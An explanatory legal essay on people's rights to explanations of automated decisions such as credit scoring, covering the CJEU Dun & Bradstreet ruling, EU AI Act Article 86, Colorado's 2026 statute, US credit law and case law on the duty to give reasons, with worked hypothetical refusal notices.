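An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of her credit standing. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit bureau. Yet CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on the academic blog Recent Developments in European Consumer Law.

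CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute went to the Federal Administrative Court. The court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by failing to explain adequately why it couldn't. That decision was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to act because it considered that the company had done enough to comply. CK challenged this refusal in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out what "meaningful information" required in practice.

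The Vienna court thought that CK should receive at least the data behind each factor in the score, the mathematical formula and the values the company had assigned to her, as CDBF, the Centre for Banking and Financial Law in Geneva, reports. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a person can require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" when it used their data to obtain a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, according to the ruling's operative part, which Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) reproduces in *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025). The explanation must also enable the person to understand which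 of their data the controller used and how.

The Court linked this duty to the safeguards in Article 22(3), because people can't usefully express their point of view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. CDBF notes that the Court therefore recognised a genuine right to an explanation, which largely ends the dispute between Wachter and her critics. The word "actually" also means that a bureau can't answer CK by describing how credit scoring generally works, because she asked what it did with her data.

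The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation is a sufficient explanation. Suppose that a bureau's formula contains 40 variables. An applicant with some mathematical training and all the right values could recalculate her score from it, but most people would not understand their score any better. A log of every operation would be even longer, and an applicant could read all of it without noticing the one entry that changed her result. The Court added that a system's complexity does not release the controller from its duty to explain.

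According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a controller could instead tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Ana's bureau, for example, could tell her what score she would have had with a higher income. The Court said only that such information could be appropriate, so a controller can choose another method if the person ends up understanding how it used their data.

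### Who decides what stays secret

Credit bureaus often refuse, as SCHUFA did, to disclose how they calculate scores, saying the method is a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

Under the ruling, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or court handling the case. The authority or court then weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see, so trade secrets don't always have to give way. Other people's data can be relevant because one way to check a score is to compare it with the scores of similar applicants.

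Under the Austrian rule, a bureau could claim secrecy, and the applicant had to prove the claim wrong without seeing the information. Now an outside authority, rather than the company, must examine the information and decide how much the company has to disclose. It might order full disclosure, let the company black out some of the weights, or decide that a plain description is enough.

The procedure still lacks detail, though. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how controllers should consult an authority. The authorities would soon have a backlog if bureaus referred every request, but if bureaus wait for a complaint, many applicants will receive a refusal that mentions trade secrets and never challenge it.

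### A pyrrhic victory for contestation?

*Dun & Bradstreet*, an article from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for contesting AI. It accepts that explanations people can understand are an improvement, but objects that the Court made people less able to assess a system independently by excluding in-depth technical information and introducing a burdensome balancing procedure.

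The lack of technical detail matters most to people who dispute something other than their data. Suppose an applicant suspects that a model uses her postcode as a proxy for ethnic origin. The bureau could give her a simple account of "the procedure and principles" which says that the model uses where people live but omits how heavily it penalises her district. She would need the weights, and probably a statistician, to make her case. Without them she has to trust the bureau, her opponent in the dispute, to have described the model accurately.

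The balancing procedure takes time, and CK's case had already taken years over €10 a month. It also puts the applicant in an awkward position, because she has to argue that she needs information she has not seen, while the company knows exactly what is in the file.

One argument for the ruling is that bureaus could previously give vague descriptions and invoke trade secrets, and people had no authoritative judgment to cite in response. Antunes, a lawyer at the intellectual property firm Inventa, argues in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (2025) that laws and practices that treat trade secrets as automatic grounds for withholding information are due for revision. The ruling also gives most applicants information they can use. Ana, for example, can notice that the bureau has her income wrong without knowing the 40 weights.

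The criticism also seems to rest on a slightly too strict reading of the ruling. The Court held that a formula is not a sufficient explanation, but an authority or court can still order a company to disclose technical details if the applicant has a good reason to need them. Applicants have no clear entitlement to those details, though, and few will fight for years to find out whether they can get them. The ruling is therefore a real gain for people whose data are wrong, but it does much less for people who think the model draws the wrong conclusion from correct data.

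Both groups face a further limit, because the duty to explain the logic is tied to automated decisions as defined in Article 22. If Ana's loan officer really assessed her application, the lender can argue that it doesn't have to explain the logic. She can still obtain her data, but she may not learn how the score influenced the officer.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act addresses this gap with a separate right to an explanation. An affected person can ask the operator for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

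The right applies to decisions that an operator bases on output from a high-risk AI system in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. These include credit scoring, recruitment, exam grading and monitoring, access to public benefits, and some uses in policing and migration. The right doesn't cover systems in point 2 of the annex, which manage critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, though they don't have to prove the harm before they can ask.

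Because Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", a decision can be "on the basis of" an output even if a loan officer thinks about it, adds information and signs the refusal. An explanation of the system's role should then cover how the officer used the score, for example whether it ruled out approval or was one consideration among several. The threshold is open to some argument, since recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. An operator could claim that its staff gave the score little weight, but it would have to say so, and the applicant could then question that claim.

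Article 86 gives a right to an explanation but not to a review or a new decision. The request goes to the operator, in Ana's case the lender, not to the bureau that calculated the score. Paragraph 3 limits the right to situations where other EU law does not already provide it, so if the lender's decision was fully automated, Ana would generally have to rely on Article 15 of the GDPR. For consumer loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation, which may leave Article 86 little to add. Article 86 should matter more to job applicants, students and benefit claimants, who don't have a similar directive.

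### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The AI Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, with exceptions set out in Article 113. Regulation 2026/1744 amended that article to postpone the main rules on Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. On a literal reading, people have therefore had that right since August 2026.

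Article 86 applies to decisions based on a "high-risk AI system", but the EU has postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. An operator can therefore argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk yet, so the right does not yet apply to anything. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislature could easily have postponed Article 86 by name.

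The operator probably has the better argument. Some systems with a listed use are exempt from the high-risk category, and without Article 6 there is no legal test to identify them. So the right formally exists already but has no practical effect until December 2027, unless a court decides otherwise. An applicant loses little by citing Article 86 in a letter today, but can't depend on it.

Operators will have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but that duty, in Chapter III, also starts in December 2027. Until then, an applicant may not know that there is an AI system to ask about. Under Article 111, the Act generally does not apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make such systems comply, but a private lender that keeps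 an old scoring model unchanged might avoid Article 86 for much longer.

### Who decided, and who holds the file

All of these rights assume that the person knows whom to ask, which can be hard to work out even for someone who works at one of the companies involved. In early 2024, an employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, complained to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, about a refused loan. She had applied through the company's staff portal for a "BancoPosta" loan, which carries the post office's brand, but the lender was Deutsche Bank.

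According to the complaint, the bank had entered her net income and existing financial commitments on a platform that Poste staff could see. The decision, as quoted in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice* (Rijo, 2026), says the application form had no space for a salary because Poste supplied that figure directly to the bank. This resembles Ana's situation. An applicant who never enters her salary has no chance to notice that someone else has entered it incorrectly.

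The employee at first complained only about the bank, but after looking at the arrangement, the Garante asked whether she wanted to include Poste. The companies' contract named each as the other's "processor", meaning a company that handles data only on another's behalf, but the Garante found that both were independent controllers. Poste collected the applications and chose a suitable product, while Deutsche Bank assessed creditworthiness and made the final decision, according to the authority's note, quoted in Help Consumatori's *Prestiti BancoPosta, il Garante Privacy sanziona Poste Italiane*.

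In two decisions of 7 October 2026, the Garante fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000 because their privacy notices didn't properly explain these roles. Poste had not adequately told applicants who received their data, including the name of the bank that decides, and the bank had not correctly identified Poste as a recipient and a controller. Poste defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue", the idea that people stop reading when given too much information. The Garante accepted that notices should be brief but not that they could leave out essential facts.

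Applicants would have had trouble working this out for themselves. According to the bank, an applicant learns only the outcome, and learns it from Poste, while the credit analysis stays between the two companies. The bank could use a free-text field to tell Poste why it had refused someone, so that Poste could explain it. Kerry Thornhill's note for the research site Contestability, *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026), discusses this arrangement and points out that an applicant who sees only the intermediary's name will send her questions to a company that did not make the decision.

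The case is only about notices. As Thornhill also notes, the Garante didn't find that any decision was automated, and it didn't examine whether the bank had given the employee adequate reasons. She would have learned from a correct notice where to send a request, but not whether the figures were right or why they led to a refusal.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado puts more of the burden on the operator. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, regulates "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" important decisions about consumers. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

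"Materially influences" is a much lower threshold than "solely". According to Particle News' *Colorado narrows AI law and replaces 2024 rules with decision-focused framework*, an output can qualify if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law could still apply even if Ana's loan officer spent an hour on her application.

The operator must give notice that it uses the technology, and must send further information within 30 days if the decision goes against the person. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* lists what this second notice has to contain:

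- a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it
- instructions and a simple process for requesting more information about the technology and the data it used
- an explanation of the person's right to correct inaccurate data and to request meaningful human review and reconsideration.

Colorado's law requires that a person who is refused be told about the technology, the data and the right to review at the same time, without having to ask. In the EU, a person may have to make an access request, a correction request and a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR to get the same information, possibly from different companies. Colorado's right to review also covers decisions in which a human took part.

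The law is weaker on enforcement, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it and people can't sue over a breach, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. In the EU, an applicant who receives a useless notice could take the company to court over it, but under this law she can only complain.

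How useful the notices are will also depend on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The state's Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. In *Making review rights usable* (2026), Contestability's comment on the draft, Thornhill asks for reasons that are specific to each decision. The comment gives the example of a job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information", which gives the applicant nothing to dispute. If the notice explained that the file showed four months of relevant experience and the employer required twelve, the applicant could dispute the record, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion. The department has not committed to this proposal.

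### Two notices to Ana

The same difference would decide whether Ana discovers the mistake in her file. Suppose that her lender's software refused her automatically. A notice that covers the required headings and little else might read like this:

> We cannot offer you a loan. We use automated decision-making, including credit scoring, to assess applications. A credit bureau calculates your score from your income, employment, debts and payment history. A lower score indicates a higher risk that a borrower will not repay. You have the right to obtain human intervention, to express your point of view and to contest the decision. Our privacy notice has more information about how we use your data.

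Every sentence in it could be true. Ana would read that the bureau had considered her income, remember that she earns a decent salary, and conclude that the problem must be something else. She might guess at an old phone bill. If she contested the decision anyway, she could only write that she disagreed with it.

A notice she could act on might read like this:

> We refused your application for a loan of €8,000 because your credit score was 540, and we refuse loans of this size to anyone who scores below 600. Our software made the decision, and no member of staff looked at your application. The credit bureau named below calculated the score. Your recorded income lowered it more than anything else. The bureau's file shows a net income of €1,100 a month, a figure the bureau received from a telephone company in May last year. If the file had shown €1,900 or more and nothing else had changed,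 you would have scored at least 600 and we would have offered you the loan. If the figure is wrong, you can send us a recent payslip. We will forward it to the bureau, ask for a new score and make a new decision within 14 days. You can also object for any other reason. A loan officer with the power to approve your application will read your objection and answer it. You can ask us or the bureau for a copy of your data, and you can complain to the data protection authority.

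Ana would see the error at once, because the notice contains the figure and not just the category. The source shows her where the mistake may have started and who else might have the same wrong number. The €1,900 threshold is just as useful, because her payslip alone couldn't prove that the error caused the refusal. If she earns more than €1,900, she can now prove that it did, which gives her a good argument for reversing the refusal as well as reviewing it.

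EU law does not clearly entitle her to all of this in one letter. She can get the income figure and its source through an access request, and Dun & Bradstreet entitles her to an explanation of how the bureau used the figure. The Court only suggested disclosing the exact threshold. The 14-day deadline and the promise to obtain a new score are the lender's own commitments.

The lender might hesitate to send the detailed notice because it reveals the lender's cut-off and a little about the bureau's model, and somebody who collected thousands of these letters could reconstruct more of that model. Applicants might also falsely claim an income of exactly €1,900, although the lender can check a payslip. These concerns are modest for ordinary credit but would be more serious for fraud detection, where knowing the precise threshold could help people stay just below it.

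The lender also chooses which threshold to disclose. It could truthfully have told Ana that it would have approved a loan of €3,000. That might have helped her with her next application, but it would not have shown her the false income figure.

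## The duty to give reasons

The duty to give reasons is a decision-maker's legal obligation to tell the person concerned the grounds for a decision. It mostly binds public bodies, so Ana generally can't invoke it against a private lender, although American credit law applies a version of it to lenders. But courts were deciding how much officials must tell people about unfavorable decisions long before lenders scored applicants by computer, and those cases are a good guide to what people need to know to contest a decision and what follows when the stated reason isn't the real one.

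### What reasons are for

Four men serving mandatory life sentences for murder brought the leading English case, *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (House of Lords, 1993). The Home Secretary, a government minister, decided how many years each man had to serve as punishment before anyone would consider releasing him. The men could work out the periods, which ranged from 11 to as many as 20 years, but the minister refused to explain them.

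Lord Mustill, who gave the main judgment, accepted that English law has no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but held that refusing them here was unfair. A prisoner had a right to argue for a shorter period, and without the reasons he might leave unanswered "some supposed fact which he could controvert", an opinion he could challenge or a policy he could argue against. In Ana's terms, these are wrong data, a wrong inference and an unacceptable rule. Lord Mustill also gave a second argument for the same result. Courts can review the minister's decision, but a prisoner who knows only his crime and the length of the period can't tell whether the minister made an error that a court could correct.

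The minister had argued that the men knew the facts of their own crimes and could work out the reasons from them. Lord Mustill replied that they did not know how the minister and the judges who advised him had interpreted those facts, or what other material he had seen. A lender that refused to give Ana reasons because she knows her own finances would make the same mistake.

Having to give reasons also makes the decision-maker more careful. A loan officer who had to write "net income €1,100 a month" next to Ana's job title might wonder whether the figure was right. Judges similarly speak of a judgment that "will not write" when they can't find legal support for the result they first favoured. This benefit depends on a person writing the reasons, because if software fills them in and sends the letter, nobody has to think about whether they make sense.

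### Reasons as commitments

The American legal scholar Schauer (2009) argues in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that giving a reason creates a commitment, an argument he first made in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons". A reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A court that gives a reason therefore announces something like a rule, and other people will rely on it. Schauer compares this to making a promise. The court is committed to following the reason in later cases unless it can point to a relevant difference.

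This commitment restricts the court's freedom in cases it can't yet foresee. Schauer uses this restriction to explain why the law doesn't require everyone to give reasons. Juries give none for their verdicts, and a trial judge who rules on an objection may say only "sustained" or "overruled".

Giving a reason commits the decision-maker to applying it in similar cases, so an affected person can object to inconsistent treatment. Suppose a lender tells Ana it refuses everyone with an income below €1,900, and she learns that it approved a colleague who earns €1,500. She can ask what distinguishes the two cases, even if she doesn't dispute the figures.

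The reasons lenders draw from scoring models often don't commit them in this way. "Your income lowered your score more than anything else" implies nothing about the next applicant with the same income, who may pass because of a long record of repaying loans. The lender could give thousands of people that reason without contradicting itself. The model does treat identical inputs identically until someone retrains or replaces it, but applicants can't see the model. A reason that includes the rule, such as "we refuse loans of this size to anyone who scores below 600", restores some of the commitment. Ana could at least object if the lender had approved someone who scored 580.

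### How much English law requires

The House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004) set the usual standard for how full the reasons must be once the duty applies. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman, had lived in a mobile home without planning permission on land she owned in the Green Belt, a protected area around London. A planning inspector allowed her to stay because of her ill health, her status as a Gypsy and the lack of any other site. The local council challenged the decision, and the Court of Appeal quashed it, partly because the court wanted a "much fuller analysis".

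The House of Lords restored the inspector's decision. English judges still quote Lord Brown's summary of the law. Reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must enable the reader to understand why the decision-maker decided as they did on the "principal important controversial issues". They can be brief and don't have to deal with every argument, but they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error. The standard does not rise with the importance of the case, though more complicated issues need more detail. The person who complains must also show that the inadequate reasons substantially prejudiced them. Lord Brown saw "no mystery as to what moved the inspector" to decide in Mrs Porter's favour, although he observed that other people might have decided against her.

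This standard is fairly lenient, and part of its justification does not apply to scoring. Lord Brown said that courts should read decision letters as addressed to people who already know the issues and arguments. The council had taken part in a public inquiry and seen the medical evidence, whereas Ana has not taken part in any proceedings. She would learn almost nothing from a letter that would be adequate for someone who had sat through an inquiry into her income, so under a fair application of the same test she must receive a fuller explanation.

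Australian federal law is more specific about what an explanation must contain. According to Lyons and colleagues, a person with standing to appeal can ask for a "statement of reasons" that contains the findings on material questions of fact, the evidence for them, and the reasons for the decision. For Ana, the finding would be a net income of €1,100, the evidence would be the telephone company's entry, and the reason would be a score below 600. Lyons and colleagues doubt that an organisation using an opaque model could easily produce such a statement. But the difficulty is mostly in giving the reasons, because an operator can usually retrieve the findings and the evidence from its files without understanding the model.

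### How much EU law requires

EU law imposes a general duty to give reasons on the EU's own institutions. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the administration's obligation to give reasons part of the right to good administration. In *Sytraval*, a 1998 case about state aid, the Court of Justice explained that the institution must set out its reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people concerned can learn why it acted and the court can review what it did. As in England, the institution needn't discuss every fact and point of law.

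Article 41 addresses EU institutions, but national authorities applying EU law have a comparable duty under its general principles. In *Heylens* (1987), the French authorities refused to recognise the Belgian diploma of a football trainer working in Lille, citing a committee's unfavourable opinion that gave no reasons. The Court held that people must be able to learn the reasons for such a refusal, so that they can decide with full knowledge whether there is any point in going to court. An authority that refuses someone by citing an unexplained score does much the same as the French authorities did.

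A 2020 visa ruling concerned a decision that depended on someone else's assessment. The Netherlands had refused two applicants because another member state objected to their entry. The Court held that the refusal must identify the objecting state, the specific ground for refusal and, where appropriate, the essence of the reasons for the objection. The refusal must also name the authority the applicant can contact about remedies in that state. A benefits office that relies on an outside company's risk score is in a similar position.

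### Due process and an automated benefit cut

The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments in New York City, where officials could stop payments before holding a full hearing. The Court required the hearing to come first, because a destitute person who wrongly loses benefits has nothing to live on while waiting. The recipient must have "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present their own case. The official must base the decision only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. To show this, the official should state the reasons and the evidence, but doesn't need to write a full legal opinion.

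The Court also required that recipients be allowed to present their case orally. Many could not write effectively, and a written submission didn't let them adapt their argument to the points that seemed to matter to the official. An online complaint form with a 500-character limit has the same weakness.

Six years later, the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* turned the approach into a general test. To decide what procedure due process requires, a court considers:

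- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

The Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. It considered his need less desperate than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits don't depend on poverty, and it regarded medical reports as fairly reliable evidence. Eldridge's claim was about the hearing, and the existing procedure already provided a summary of the evidence, access to the file through a representative, a chance to reply in writing before the benefits stopped, and written reasons. Many people who lose benefits because of software get fewer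 protections.

Suppose a state introduces software to set the hours of home care for disabled people on low incomes. The software cuts 5,000 people's care from 40 hours a week to 28, and each person receives a letter that says only "Your assessed needs have changed." In 300 of these cases, the cut results from an error in the person's record, such as an entry that they can get out of bed unaided.

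The private interest is strong. These people are poor and may be unable to wash or eat without help, so their situation is closer to *Goldberg* than to *Mathews*. Back payments can't make up for months without care.

To assess the risk of error, a court would ask how many mistakes a better notice could prevent. With the vague letter, perhaps 30 of the 300 people would discover the mistake. If the letter listed the entries about each person and showed which ones reduced their hours, perhaps 150 would. The better notice would then prevent 120 more wrongful cuts.

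If each detailed notice costs $10, the state pays $50,000 for all 5,000, or about $417 for each wrongful cut it prevents. At $20 an hour, the 12 lost hours of care are worth $240 a week, so preventing a wrongful cut is worth more than it costs if the cut would have lasted at least two weeks. Oral hearings for everyone are harder to justify on these figures. At $600 each, they would cost $3 million, and if they caught another 60 errors, the state would spend $50,000 per error. It could greatly reduce this cost by holding hearings only for people who ask for one after reading a detailed notice.

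Courts don't normally calculate these figures, and the Court in *Mathews* warned that financial cost alone isn't decisive. The example still shows why a demand for information usually has a better chance than a demand for a hearing. Automation also changes the second factor. The Court assessed the risk of error across cases in general, which works against a person whose case is unusual. But a mistake in the software's formula, unlike a single caseworker's mistake, affects everyone with the same characteristics, so it may raise the general risk enough to require a new safeguard.

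### When the reasons change

An organisation that has given a bad reason will often look for a better one once somebody objects. In the US, *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) restricts this by requiring courts to judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, relying on earlier court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal. The SEC's lawyers also defended the refusal by citing the agency's own experience, but the Court would not consider this because the SEC had not relied on it at the time.

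The SEC reconsidered the managers' case, reached the same result on grounds drawn from its experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The *Chenery* rule makes the agency, rather than its lawyers, take responsibility for a reason, but it does not guarantee a different outcome.

The corresponding English case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). Andrei Ermakov applied for housing as a homeless person. In January 1994 the council refused, saying he had made himself homeless by leaving accommodation in Greece where he could reasonably have stayed. It was not satisfied that his family had suffered harassment there. By June the council had admitted that this reason was inaccurate. Its principal homelessness officer then gave the court fundamentally different reasons in a sworn statement. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council rely on them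 and quashed the decision.

Lord Justice Hutchison allowed some later evidence, according to the case summary *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*. A public body may use it to correct a transcription error or clarify loose wording, but it should provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". The distinction depends on the facts. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Loud and clear*, a judge found it "plainly appropriate" for a council to rely on amplified reasons from its licensing committee. But in a case described by the trade publication Local Government Lawyer, a council's recorded reasons treated a plan for 25 houses as consistent with a policy that allowed about 12. The council later gave evidence that everyone at the meeting had known the plan broke the policy. The trial judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal held the council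 to its recorded reasons.

Similarly, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Michel v Parliament* (1981) that an institution can't make up for a missing statement of reasons by giving its reasons once the case is in court. By then the person has already had to decide whether to sue.

These rules matter for automated decisions because operators often produce explanations only after a complaint. Suppose the state in the home-care example gives the court a list of the entries that reduced a claimant's hours. If the software used those entries, the list elucidates the original letter, and an English court might admit it. If the state discovers that an entry was wrong and argues that a doctor's report would have justified the cut anyway, it is offering a new reason.

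The case is harder to classify if the state corrects the entry, runs the software again and gets the same 28 hours. The first decision still rested on a false fact, but sending it back might achieve nothing. Since 2015, English courts have generally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the error. An agency can produce evidence of this much more easily by rerunning a model than by asking officials what they would have done. The claimant should therefore ask to see the rerun and check whether the agency changed anything besides the wrong entry.

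### A reason that nobody acted on

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a stated reason that would have been lawful if true. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The record showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, long before the request. His staff had sought a request from other departments, and the Justice Department had at first shown no interest.

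The Court accepted that the evidence before Ross could have supported adding the question. It still sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because his explanation appeared "contrived". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the duty to explain is meant to ensure that agencies give genuine reasons that courts and the public can scrutinise. The government then abandoned the question.

The ruling is narrow. US courts normally don't investigate officials' motives, and an agency may have unstated reasons alongside the stated one. The challengers succeeded because they had obtained an unusually full set of internal documents. A benefit claimant who suspects that an official simply accepted a score and then found a respectable reason for it will rarely have such evidence. Software that can write a plausible justification for any outcome makes such a substitution easier.

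### Courts and algorithms

Disputes about official models are older than AI. Around 1980 the House of Lords considered a local inquiry into a motorway, at which the government relied on traffic forecasts from a statistical model. *Administrative Law Values IV*, a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, quotes Lord Diplock as saying that objectors must have enough information "to enable them to challenge the accuracy of any facts". But the judges held that the inspector could refuse to let objectors cross-examine officials about the forecasting method, a topic they considered unsuitable for a local inquiry.

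Houston teachers challenged their scores from EVAAS, a system that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. They needed to test the calculation, but the vendor kept it secret. The district did not check the scores it received, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them.

In May 2017, before any trial, a federal judge rejected the teachers' claim that using the scores was irrational but allowed their claim about unfair procedure to proceed. He reasoned that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and that teachers with no access to the calculation could not find out whether theirs was wrong. Because the system calculated the scores together, correcting one teacher's score might also change everyone else's, and the district treated this as a reason not to correct individual errors. The case then settled, with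 the district agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of these scores as long as nobody could verify them.

When a public body makes serious decisions with a secret algorithm, the remedy, in the judge's view, is to stop the practice. He did not order the vendor to reveal its trade secrets. The district can either buy a system it can explain or use the secret one for something less important.

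Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further in two 2019 cases about teachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to allocate posts nationally, and some teachers were sent far from home without being told how it had ranked their preferences. The court treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, so people must be able to learn the rule in terms they can understand, and judges must be able to review it. In the second case, the court rejected the vendor's confidentiality as a defence, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that such power requires.

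In a 2022 case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, the EU Court of Justice held that authorities could not use self-learning systems that change their criteria without human intervention, because the governing directive required criteria set in advance. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why they flagged a passenger, which could deprive that passenger of an effective remedy. The Court counted this opacity against the technology rather than excusing the authority from explaining.

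In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the transparency group Civio the source code of BOSCO, the software that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had found that the software wrongly refused some eligible people. Lower courts had denied it the code, citing intellectual property and security. The case concerned public access to information, so it gives refused applicants no new right to individual reasons. But a group with programmers can now look for errors in the software's rules that an applicant with a single refusal letter could hardly find.

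### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act extends the duty to private lenders in the US. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

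The official commentary on Regulation B adds rules for scoring systems. The reasons a lender gives must relate to factors the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

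The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose that the bureau used a simple scorecard and that Ana's result looked like this:

| Factor | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 230 | 225 | none |
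| Existing debts | 140 | 145 | 5 |
| Income | 80 | 130 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 540 | 600 | 60 |

Income is the main reason, followed by time in her job. This ranking is easy to calculate because a scorecard adds up separate points. Many machine-learning models have no such points, so the lender needs another method to rank the factors, and different methods can produce different rankings.

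The lender wouldn't have to tell Ana what income it had used. Regulation B does not require it to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" could be enough. That is still more useful than a list of everything the bureau considers, because she would know which part of her file to check. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relies on a bureau's report to name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. With the information required by these two laws, Ana would probably find the €1,100.

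The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. The 2022 circular covered lenders that use complex algorithms "in any aspect of their credit decisions", according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Under it, lenders could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their model was too complicated for them to identify those reasons. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the closest item from its sample checklist if that item did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

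The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the regulator withdrew 67 documents. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The Act and Regulation B remain in force despite the withdrawal. They require specific reasons and make no exception for complicated models. Applicants can also sue lenders directly, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), a legal advocacy group, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A lender that can't say why its model refused someone therefore still risks breaking the law, but it has less reason to expect the federal regulator to pursue it.

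### Whether machines face a double standard

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan objected in 2019 that people demand more from algorithms than from human decision-makers. People often don't know what caused their own decisions, and the explanations they sincerely offer may be wrong. In a Swedish experiment, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Nobody expects a loan officer to explain a decision by describing what happened in their brain, so Zerilli and colleagues argue that an algorithm should only have to meet the standard applied to people, which is to justify a decision in terms of aims and evidence.

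Schauer supports part of the objection. He describes judicial opinions as largely after-the-fact support for a conclusion the judge may have reached another way, and he considers the demand for judicial candour exaggerated. If the law accepts this from judges, it seems odd to reject a credit decision because nobody can trace every step in the model.

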